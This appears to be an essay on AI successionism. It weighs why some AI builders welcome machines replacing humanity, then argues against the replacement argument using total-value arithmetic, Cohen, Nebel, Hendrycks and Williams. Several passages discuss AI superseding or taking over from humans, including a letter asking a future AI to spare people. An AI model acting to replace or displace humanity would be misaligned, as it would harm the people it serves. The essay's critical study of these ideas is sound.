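Kulveit's quotations show that these ideas exist, but not why people adopted them. He reports no interviews or surveys, so his claim that people adopted them for comfort is conjecture. He expects the pressure to grow as human-level AI gets closer, and to be strongest among people with close ties to its developers. If he is right, successionism should be more common inside AI companies than among, say, chemists, which a survey could check.

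Kulveit's explanation doesn't fit the early history well. Butler wrote about machine successors in 1863, before there was any AI to feel guilty about. Moravec first published his argument in 1978, a year before his robot took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. Kulveit could fairly answer that he is explaining why the idea spreads, not who thought of it, but he would still need another explanation for Moravec.

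One reader of Kulveit's essay made a different objection, that most successionists never felt the fear. The reader argued that they trusted in progress and didn't seriously consider the downside, so they had no tension to relieve.

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalled reading a draft of computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about losing control of AI. He understood the argument but kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He wrote that it is painful to think you may have contributed to something very destructive, and that people tend to brush the thought aside or look for reassurance.

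This is almost exactly the first tension on Kulveit's list. But Bengio took reassurance from the belief that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He doesn't say he was ever drawn to the idea that AI should replace people, and when he stopped feeling reassured, he started warning the public.

### Prestige and money

Moravec, Kurzweil and similar authors mostly reject the God of the Bible, but Geraci argues that they use biblical themes of salvation to give their books "cultural authority". That authority attracts attention and funding.

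He documents the attention Kurzweil had received by 2010. *Rolling Stone* had profiled Kurzweil, and the Tribeca Film Festival had chosen a film about him as one of 24 from more than 2,200 submissions. Congress had invited him to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill. Google had helped to fund Singularity University, which used his books as textbooks at a NASA site in California, and more than 1,200 people had applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

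The effect on funding is less clear. Geraci says advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. But he doesn't separate Kurzweil's influence from that of the scientists and companies who wanted the money for ordinary reasons. He also concedes that robotics research doesn't depend on promises of immortality, which have little to do with building a firefighting robot.

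Researchers can also raise money without religious language. Rehak (2025) points out in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to solicit research funds. Their proposal was ambitious in seeking to make machines do things only humans could do, but it did not propose leaving the earth to them.

The attention a story brings doesn't prove that its teller sought it. Geraci interviewed roboticists and AI researchers for his book, but his case about Moravec and Kurzweil rests largely on what they published. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci recalls that Moravec once emailed him that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it, which would be an odd reply from someone seeking publicity.

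Geraci now thinks the financial motive is fairly new. He told the Associated Press, in *AI Apocalypse?* (2025), that twenty years ago the fantasy "wasn't really generating a lot of money", whereas Sam Altman has a financial incentive to say that human-level AI is just around the corner. Money is therefore a poor explanation for Moravec and a better one for today's executives. Even for them, it mainly explains why they would say that AI will soon be powerful, not why anyone would say that it should replace humanity, since most customers would presumably find that off-putting.

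Some critics think frightening stories also help sell AI. Religion News Service quotes the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who argue that talking about the danger of AI is a way to hype its power: "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." According to ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, the writer Cory Doctorow makes a similar point. They may be right about some executives. But if hopeful and frightening stories both count as advertising, it is hard to imagine a story about powerful AI that wouldn't. The explanation also fits Geoffrey Hinton badly. He pioneered methods behind modern AI, left his job at Google in 2023, and now wants the public to press politicians to act on the risks.

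### A charter for the builders

Between 1915 and 1918 the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski did fieldwork among the Trobriand Islanders, to whom Helmreich later compared artificial life researchers. In the islanders' origin myths, ancestors came out of the ground at particular places, and this justified claims to the land there. Malinowski concluded that such myths work as charters, stories about the distant past that people use to settle who is entitled to what now.

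Schmer-Galunder (2026) applies this idea to Silicon Valley in *Culture in the Code*, arguing that founders who present themselves as visionary disruptors are claiming authority as well as promoting a brand. If so, we would expect people to tell whichever story supports their own claim to authority.

This would explain why the maker is so important in builders' stories. If an AI is a child and its engineer is the parent, the engineer seems entitled to decide what it inherits, an authority nobody would grant to someone who designs household appliances. If AI will inevitably succeed humans, its builders also don't need the public's permission. Larry Page reportedly appealed to cosmic evolution in this way when arguing with Elon Musk, who didn't accept the argument.

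The idea also applies to people who tell cautionary stories. Wiener used tales of disastrous wishes to support his demand that human experts stay involved in what machines do. People who bring up *Frankenstein* in debates about AI often want more control over AI laboratories.

But nearly every story helps somebody's case, so charters are too easy to find. Malinowski lived among the people whose myths he was explaining, whereas Schmer-Galunder relies on other scholars' work and on what founders are known for saying, and reports no interviews with founders or disputes that a story settled. Applying Malinowski's idea to AI is therefore a reasonable analogy, but nobody has properly tested it.

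Schmer-Galunder also suggests that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up both assume that human-level AI is inevitable, but not everyone who fears it does. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, seems to think it can be stopped. He helped organise a 2023 letter, signed by more than 33,000 people, that asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems. He told the Associated Press that companies should make AI a useful tool and stay away from the race to build "an alternative God".

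### Outliving death

In a passage of *Mind Children* that Geraci quotes, Moravec wrote that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst aspect of personal death. He and Kurzweil hope to avoid that loss by moving minds into machines. They also expect future minds to simulate dead people so accurately that the replicas would be as good as the originals. Geraci writes in *The Cult of Kurzweil* (Religion Dispatches) that most practices the movement encourages are meant to keep a person alive until uploading is possible. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds the same hope of escaping the body among present-day futurists.

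This explanation requires less guesswork than the others because these writers openly say they want to live much longer. Kurzweil also conceded to the Associated Press that AI is his religion. In the same article, Geraci suggested that AI may appeal to people in Silicon Valley who have given up ordinary religion but still want transcendence. His suggestion is plausible, but he offers no survey of them to support it.

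The wish to survive explains Moravec's operation much better than it explains Richard Sutton's views, since Sutton doesn't promise that anyone will live on in a machine. He might hope to live on through his work, as some people hope to live on through their books. His pride in starting a great transition fits this, and so does the remark by a researcher at Faggella's symposium that the human spirit would survive in AI trained on human writing. But neither of them gave this as the reason for their views, so it remains a guess.

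Wanting to leave something behind is also very common. People plant trees and pay for libraries without wanting anything to replace humanity. In his essay, Bengio mentions his grandson, then 20 months old, when explaining why he can't ignore the risk. Someone who hopes a grandchild will outlive them has a strong reason to want humanity to continue.

### Opposite stories from the same job

Wiener warned about learning machines, while Moravec was happy to leave them the universe. Bengio and Sutton also disagree, although their backgrounds are even more alike. Both are computer scientists in Canada who have studied machine learning for decades and won the Turing Award. Bengio warns of catastrophe, a fear Sutton calls exaggerated.

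Both men will die, both presumably want to think well of their life's work, and both are famous enough to get attention whatever they say. These shared pressures can't by themselves explain why they disagree. Kulveit's account allows for the disagreement, because he claims only that people will find some way to relieve the tension, and someone who sounds the alarm can be a hero too. But it doesn't predict who will welcome succession and who will fight it.

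Bengio attributes his own change of mind to evidence. ChatGPT impressed him within a month or two of its release, and he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

People aren't always right about why they changed their minds, and Bengio says he is probably still biased. He asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty. But his new view meant questioning the value of his own research, and he writes that on some days he wishes he could brush that view away, so it seems unlikely that he adopted it for comfort.

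### When the arguments persuade

Arguments might persuade a builder to become a successionist, just as evidence can persuade one to become a critic. Someone could reason that experiences matter regardless of what kind of body has them, that machines may one day be conscious, and that such minds could be far happier and more numerous than humans. A future full of them might then be better than a human one. Each step is open to dispute, but a thoughtful person who feels no guilt and has no financial stake in AI could accept them all.

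If successionists usually reach their view this way, some of them should have no stake in AI, and good objections should sometimes change their minds. At least one successionist, a reader who replied to Kulveit, doesn't work in AI. This reader thinks powerful AI is the best way to ensure that some intelligence survives, because humans will probably destroy themselves anyway.

Kulveit doubts that many successionists reason their way to the view. He argues that ethics and long-range forecasting are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. He adds that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses, though this is his impression and not a count. Even if it is accurate, it suggests only that the arguments are bad, and people often believe bad arguments simply because they haven't noticed the flaws.

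The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a comment on the essay, called it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. He also thought someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Such an essay might point out that people who expect a catastrophe can feel they hold an enormously important secret. Another reader said the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that this feeling is part of the belief's appeal. A third wondered whether being nearly certain of doom might be the comfortable belief. More bad news hardly hurts someone who already expects the worst, and that person needn't feel that the fate of the universe depends on their own success. Kulveit said he had overlapping concerns about belief in doom and agreed that he could have used several ideologies as examples.

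Explaining why a belief spreads doesn't show that it is false. Kulveit doesn't claim that it does, and he gives his reasons for rejecting successionism in an appendix. One is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery.

Such an explanation can make someone's opinion less useful as evidence. A car salesman on commission will praise a car whether or not it is any good, so his praise is no reason to buy it. The car might still be excellent, and the buyer can have a mechanic check it. Similarly, if AI builders would welcome succession whether or not it was good, their enthusiasm is no evidence that it is good. But their arguments can still be judged, because anyone can check whether Sutton's conclusion follows from his premises without knowing how he feels about his job. Likewise, an AI company may well profit from warning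 that its product is dangerous, but the product could still be dangerous.

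## What the stories imply about the worth of existing life

Some arguments for succession rest on beliefs about worth that creation stories encourage but rarely state. A story about clever beings arising from simple ones can easily lead people to think that designed things are better than evolved ones, that whatever comes later is better, and that more intelligent beings matter more. They can then easily conclude that it is acceptable for beings who matter more to replace those who matter less, but that conclusion could be false even if the other beliefs were true.

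### The shame of having been born

The German Jewish philosopher Günther Anders noticed the first of these beliefs long before successionism had a name. In 1942, in exile from Nazi Germany, he wrote that he had found signs of a new kind of shame, according to the encyclopedia article *Günther Anders*. People felt this "Promethean shame", as he called it, when they compared themselves with the excellent things they manufactured. They were ashamed, he wrote, "that we were born and not manufactured". He developed the idea in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), which came out in English only in 2025.

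Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* explains that people can feel this shame without another person or a god watching. They wish they could be repaired and replaced like machines. Its example is the worker in Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times* who can't keep up with an assembly line and falls into the machinery. Hans Moravec seems to have felt something similar when he dismissed even genetically improved humans as second-rate robots.

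Anders described a feeling but didn't measure how common it was. Most people don't feel ashamed in front of household machines such as dishwashers. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, also objects that Anders blames machines for what may be the fault of capitalism. His objection seems right about Chaplin's worker, since a manager set the speed of the line.

The belief behind the shame is mistaken in any case. Something made on purpose may serve that purpose well, but the purpose may be bad. Zeus had Pandora made to hurt men, and she did. Nobody designed humans to do a job, so a person can't be a failed or outdated product.

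*AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) summarises a more careful comparison by Max Tegmark. Life 1.0, such as trees and insects, depends almost entirely on its genes. Life 2.0, mainly humans, can also learn. Life 3.0 would be machines that can redesign their own software and hardware. Shapiro, who used to be a successionist, calls the model "entirely unassailable" as an account of the physical facts. But the model ranks beings by how much of themselves they can change, which isn't the same as how good they are, since a machine that could rewrite everything about itself could also remove its kindness.

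### Bootloaders and stepping stones

In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and loads the main software. Many people took Musk to mean that superintelligence should replace humans, according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). That would be a change in his views, since he once told Larry Page he was pro-human. But Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards, and computers keep their bootloaders because they need them for the next start.

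In his interview with The Trajectory, Martin Rees likewise described humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and designed intelligence. A stepping stone is useful only for getting to the other side, but people's lives also matter to the people living them. If each stage of history mattered only because of the next, nothing would matter until the last stage, which may never come.

In the old stories, what comes later isn't always better. Hesiod's golden race comes before the silver and bronze ones, and in Genesis people start out in a garden and lose it. Evolution doesn't guarantee improvement either. Some cave fish are blind although their ancestors could see, because eyes are of little use in the dark.

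### Does intelligence make a being matter more?

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found seven chains of reasoning, from six speakers, in which AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species. In this argument, machines match human abilities, humans no longer have a necessary role, and AI takes over. This may be a reasonable forecast, but it gives humans no reason to accept the result. Nobody thinks a retired bus driver matters less because she is no longer needed to run the buses.

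*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence tends to undermine the survival of those who have it, and that artificial general intelligence would face the same problem. Humans, unlike bacteria, have built weapons that could destroy their own civilisation. The paper grants that intelligence may also be valuable because it makes understanding, beauty and moral thought possible.

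Intelligence can affect how much a being has to lose. A person with plans for the next thirty years probably loses more by dying than a mouse does, and a machine with plans for the next thousand might lose more still. But greater intelligence doesn't make a toothache hurt more, and most people don't think a clever adult matters more than a baby. Anders's father, William Stern, is best known for his work on the intelligence quotient, yet Anders credited him with planting "the notion of human dignity" in his son.

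### The replacement argument

Daniel Faggella's image of humanity as a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, which *The people who want AI to replace humanity* recounts, can be turned into an argument:

1. Conscious experience is what makes the universe worth anything.
2. A being matters because of the experience it has, whatever kind of being it is.
3. With the same resources, machines could have more good experience than humans.
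4. The best future is the one with the most good experience in total.
5. People should bring about the best future, even if that means replacing those who already exist.
6. So people should let machines replace humanity.

In a thought experiment, a life no better than nothing scores 0 and a good human life scores 80. Ten billion people live on Earth, and the resources that support them could instead support either of two populations of conscious machines.

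| Who gets the resources | Number | Score each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion |
| Barely contented machines | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 trillion |
| Very happy machines | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |

On a total-value view, each group of machines scores 200 billion higher than the people. Ranking the barely contented machines above the people is a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives.

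Comparing averages instead of totals would rule out replacing people with barely contented machines, but not with very happy ones, which still average 100 to the people's 80. The argument depends on the premise about replacing those who already exist, which treats a loss to them as fully made good by a gain to somebody else.

The same argument would justify replacing the present population with ten billion new humans who each scored 81, yet hardly anyone thinks that people should die to make room for slightly happier people. It would also justify replacing the machines once somebody designed ones that scored 101.

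Even if the universe is big enough for everyone, a total-value view still implies that the machines should have Earth too, however many other planets they have. Suppose machines on other planets already have a total value of 1 trillion. Letting people keep Earth brings the total to 1.8 trillion, but giving Earth to the machines brings it to 2 trillion.

### Cohen's statue

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected this way of thinking about valuable things. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Suppose a sculptor can make a slightly better statue only by destroying a fine one. Cohen wrote that someone who happily agrees to this treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". Describing people as torches similarly treats them as mere vessels of value.

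In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2022) accepts that people should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but thinks Cohen's principle covers too much. Nebel sees no reason to keep a pleasant sensation if a more pleasant one could replace it. Nebel also imagines scholars who own a valuable forgery of Aristotle's lost book on comedy and can get the real book by destroying the forgery. Cohen's principle gives them a reason to keep the forgery, but their loyalty should be to the original. Nebel therefore limits the bias to valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, because people have reason to care about what is good for those beings.

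This argument works well against killing people, but less well if humanity ends because everyone freely decides not to have children, since then nobody dies early. Cohen's broader principle still applies, because humanity, its languages and its cities are valuable things that already exist.

Defenders of the total view can try to accommodate Cohen's point by counting historical significance as a kind of value, as Sass notes in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*. If human history were worth 300 billion points, humanity's total would be 1.1 trillion, compared with 1 trillion for the machines, but machines worth 1.2 trillion would still outweigh humanity. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains the bias by the pain of losing things people are attached to. This fits how people feel about an old house, but it would be an unreliable defence of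 humanity, since people might become more attached to their chatbots than to their neighbours.

The review *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes that Cohen's bias towards keeping what already exists isn't absolute. A museum might well give up a minor statue to get a masterpiece, and successionists promise forms of bliss that humans can't imagine. But the bias must be very strong when it comes to people, since few would kill a healthy friend to bring a thousand happy strangers into existence.

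### Weighing by connection

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) tries to build a similar bias into the arithmetic. He imagines the mayor of Chicago selling the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels pleasure thousands of times more intense than any human's. The sale might be justified if we simply added up all the pleasure, but Hendrycks thinks it would betray the people the mayor is supposed to serve.

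His solution is to multiply each being's wellbeing (*w*) by its connectedness (*c*) to an existing pattern, such as a city's shared history and relationships, and then add up the results:

S = Σ *c* × *w*

He also divides the credit for each piece of the pattern among everyone who carries it. If a trillion machines all carry the same single piece, each gets a trillionth of the credit. Together they count for no more than one machine with that piece and their average wellbeing. Making more copies therefore adds nothing, which solves the problem of the barely contented machines.

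The formula deals less well with very happy beings. If they inherited most of humanity's memories and relationships, as Moravec hoped, it could rank them above humans. It also has the unpleasant implication that a lonely man with ordinary opinions would count for less than an eccentric with many friends. A mayor may have special duties to the city's residents, but those duties are surely no stronger towards the residents who are more interesting.

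### Williams and the charge of speciesism

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought people could favour humans without apologising for it. *Science and Speciesism* counts him among a minority of ethicists who have explicitly defended some version of speciesism. Grau (2016) explains and defends Williams's argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

Williams held that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important, and that humans simply matter more to us. Critics say that something like reason or the ability to feel should count instead, and Williams asked why. If the reason is that people care about these qualities, people also care about humans. A critic who replies that the qualities are "simply better" seems to imagine them being "cheered on by the universe". Faggella invites people to ask "cosmic questions", but if Williams is right, consciousness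 isn't important from any cosmic point of view.

Williams then imagined visitors from space who are wiser than humans and conclude that the universe would be better without us. He suspected that some of his opponents would have to side with the visitors. People who resisted could appeal to loyalty to their species. He compared this to a group's loyalty to its culture when another group tries to absorb it.

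The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could also say "he's one of us" and refuse to give a further reason. Grau replies that racists have usually either discriminated without giving reasons or invented false ones, for example about intelligence, while people who believe in human rights openly treat being human as a reason in itself. This difference doesn't show which loyalties are acceptable. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* make the same objection, that favouring one's own group always needs some justification.

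Humans can justify preferring their own kind when they decline to be replaced by machines. Loyalty allows parents to feed their own children first, but not to steal food from the children next door. Racists harm people who already exist, but humans who decline to be replaced do no harm to machines that nobody has built, because there is no one yet to be harmed. If conscious machines did exist, people would owe them fair treatment, but would not have to give them the whole planet.

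Successionists can reply that their view doesn't need a cosmic justification either. They are human, they care about consciousness wherever it occurs, and they would prefer a future with more of it. Grau accepts that Williams has no real argument against someone who just doesn't value humanity as such. Williams shows that wanting humanity to continue isn't a mistake, but he doesn't prove that successionists are wrong.

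### If nobody is home

The table assumed that the machines have experiences. If they don't, both machine futures score 0. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave sharply conflicting reasons for and against the possibility of machines having experiences. One reason against was that AI systems have no brain waves. Some respondents leaned towards the view that a mind depends on what a system does, at a fairly general level, which would make conscious machines possible soon.

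If the machines only might be conscious, their expected total is 1 trillion times the chance that they are, which exceeds the people's 800 billion only if that chance is above 80 percent. But if successionists promise a total a thousand times larger, a chance of just over 0.08 percent is enough, so doubt about machine consciousness can't refute their argument by itself if they can keep raising the total.

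A better answer is to wait. If finding out whether machines are conscious took a thousand years, and a machine civilisation would last a billion, the delay would lose about a millionth of its value. Replacing humans with machines that turned out not to be conscious would lose all of it, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. So even someone who cares only about the total amount of value should want humans to stay until the question is settled.

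Uncertainty about whether machines have morally important interests is also a reason to treat them carefully. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that if there were even a 1 percent chance that a digital worker called Emma had such interests, her makers would have to justify how they treat her. That is reasonable, just as a 1 percent chance that someone is inside a building is a good reason not to demolish it. But it doesn't follow that her makers should hand the world over to her.

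### A better forest

In a 2026 exchange on the online forum LessWrong, an essay used a forest as an analogy for replacing humanity. It imagined a man enjoying the forest when a "forest successionist" offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones that would have more of whatever he likes about it. The man's reasons for liking real plants are hard to list, and the essay argued that the same is true of people's reasons for valuing love and happiness. If people can't say exactly what they value, it argued, they shouldn't let anyone replace it with something that merely scores higher on a list.

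One commenter replied that plastic would obviously be worse and described a forest that might be better, with redwood-sized trees that people could climb, peaches and walnuts, fireflies and glowing mushrooms, and no ticks. The commenter also pointed out that existing forests are hardly untouched, since loggers have cut 96 percent of the old redwood forest on America's West Coast. The commenter wouldn't replace every forest, because variety is valuable, but would gladly replace many of the poorer ones. Another reader thought the forest successionist was clearly right.

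The commenter has a point, since people often replant damaged forests and a principle that forbade this would be silly. Cohen's bias needn't forbid replanting, because the bias isn't absolute and bringing back lost trees restores something valuable.

But the new forest is better mainly for the people who walk in it. They can climb the trees, eat the peaches and go home without tick bites. If machines replaced humanity, people wouldn't be there to enjoy the improvement, so it would be more like improving the forest by getting rid of its visitors.

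The commenter also imagined people who come to know a wise and compassionate AI and prefer it to any children they might have. The commenter argued that anyone who expects to hold this view correctly in fifty years might as well adopt it now. But people can't know that they will be right in fifty years unless they already have good reason to think the view is true.

### What birth supplies

Creation stories can also make natural life look more valuable by showing what a maker left out. Frankenstein's creature is fully grown on its first day. When it learns how families raise children, it realises that "no mother had blessed me with smiles and caresses". A human baby is small and helpless, and is usually born to people who have been expecting it. These ordinary facts seem like achievements once the reader has seen a creature made without them.

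In *R.U.R.*, young Rossum leaves childhood out of his robots. A child's helplessness is a large part of why parents and children become attached, though it looks like a defect to an engineer. Hendrycks notes that adults give up sleep, money and freedom for babies far less intelligent than themselves. He hopes a shared history could lead AI to care about people in a similar way.

People who are ashamed of having been born may be overlooking most of what they got from it, which is the care that usually comes with birth. A maker can provide some of that care too, as the kind professor in *Astro Boy* does. Being born also has real drawbacks, since childbirth has killed a huge number of women, and someone with a failing kidney has every reason to wish that human organs were as easy to replace as machine parts.

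### The animals

Most of these stories contain little about animals. Genesis is a partial exception, since Noah saves them from the flood and God's promise afterwards covers every living creature. In *Frankenstein*, Victor takes some of his materials from a slaughterhouse, while the creature says it can live on acorns and berries and doesn't need to kill lambs.

The replacement argument has to count animals, because many of them are probably conscious too. Including them could lower humanity's score. If 30 billion farm animals had lives so bad that each scored −10, they would cut the human total from 800 billion to 500 billion. Treating the animals better would be a much simpler remedy than replacing people, which a successionist might propose. The argument could also be used to justify replacing wild animals, since machines could use their land as well.

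The replies to it differ over what should be protected. Cohen's principle covers a forest as well as the owls in it. Nebel's covers the owls, because things can go well or badly for them, but probably not the forest. Williams thought that people should extend their sympathy to animals but could still put humans first, though he left unclear how much priority humans could have. The teaching notes on his essay suggest that humans may not be more important than all the other species on Earth combined, and give an estimate of 10 million for those species.

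Some writers start from life as a whole. In *The Dawn of a Mindful Universe*, Gleiser (2025) argues for putting life at the centre of ethics because Earth is so unusual among the trillions of worlds in our galaxy. Rarity makes a good thing harder to replace, though it doesn't make a thing good. A cosmologist in Faggella's series says that humanity is not the centre of value (The Trajectory, *Life Is Bigger Than Humanity*). Accepting this doesn't settle what should happen to humans, since Gleiser concludes that people should protect the living world, while Faggella wants them to build a successor.

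*Epistle to the Successor* is a letter asking a future AI to spare humanity and "the ecological conditions on Earth that allow humanity to survive". Its arguments are meant to avoid centring on humans, but this request values forests and oceans mainly because they keep humans alive. A machine could grant it by keeping a few million people in an enclosed habitat and letting most other life die.

People who write such letters have a practical reason to think about how humans treat gorillas. If humans may take gorillas' land because humans are cleverer, a machine cleverer than humans may take human land for the same reason. People could instead appeal to loyalty to their own species, but that wouldn't persuade the machine, which could be loyal to other machines. A rule that stronger beings must leave room for weaker ones would give the machine a reason to spare people, but it would also require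 people to give gorillas more forest.
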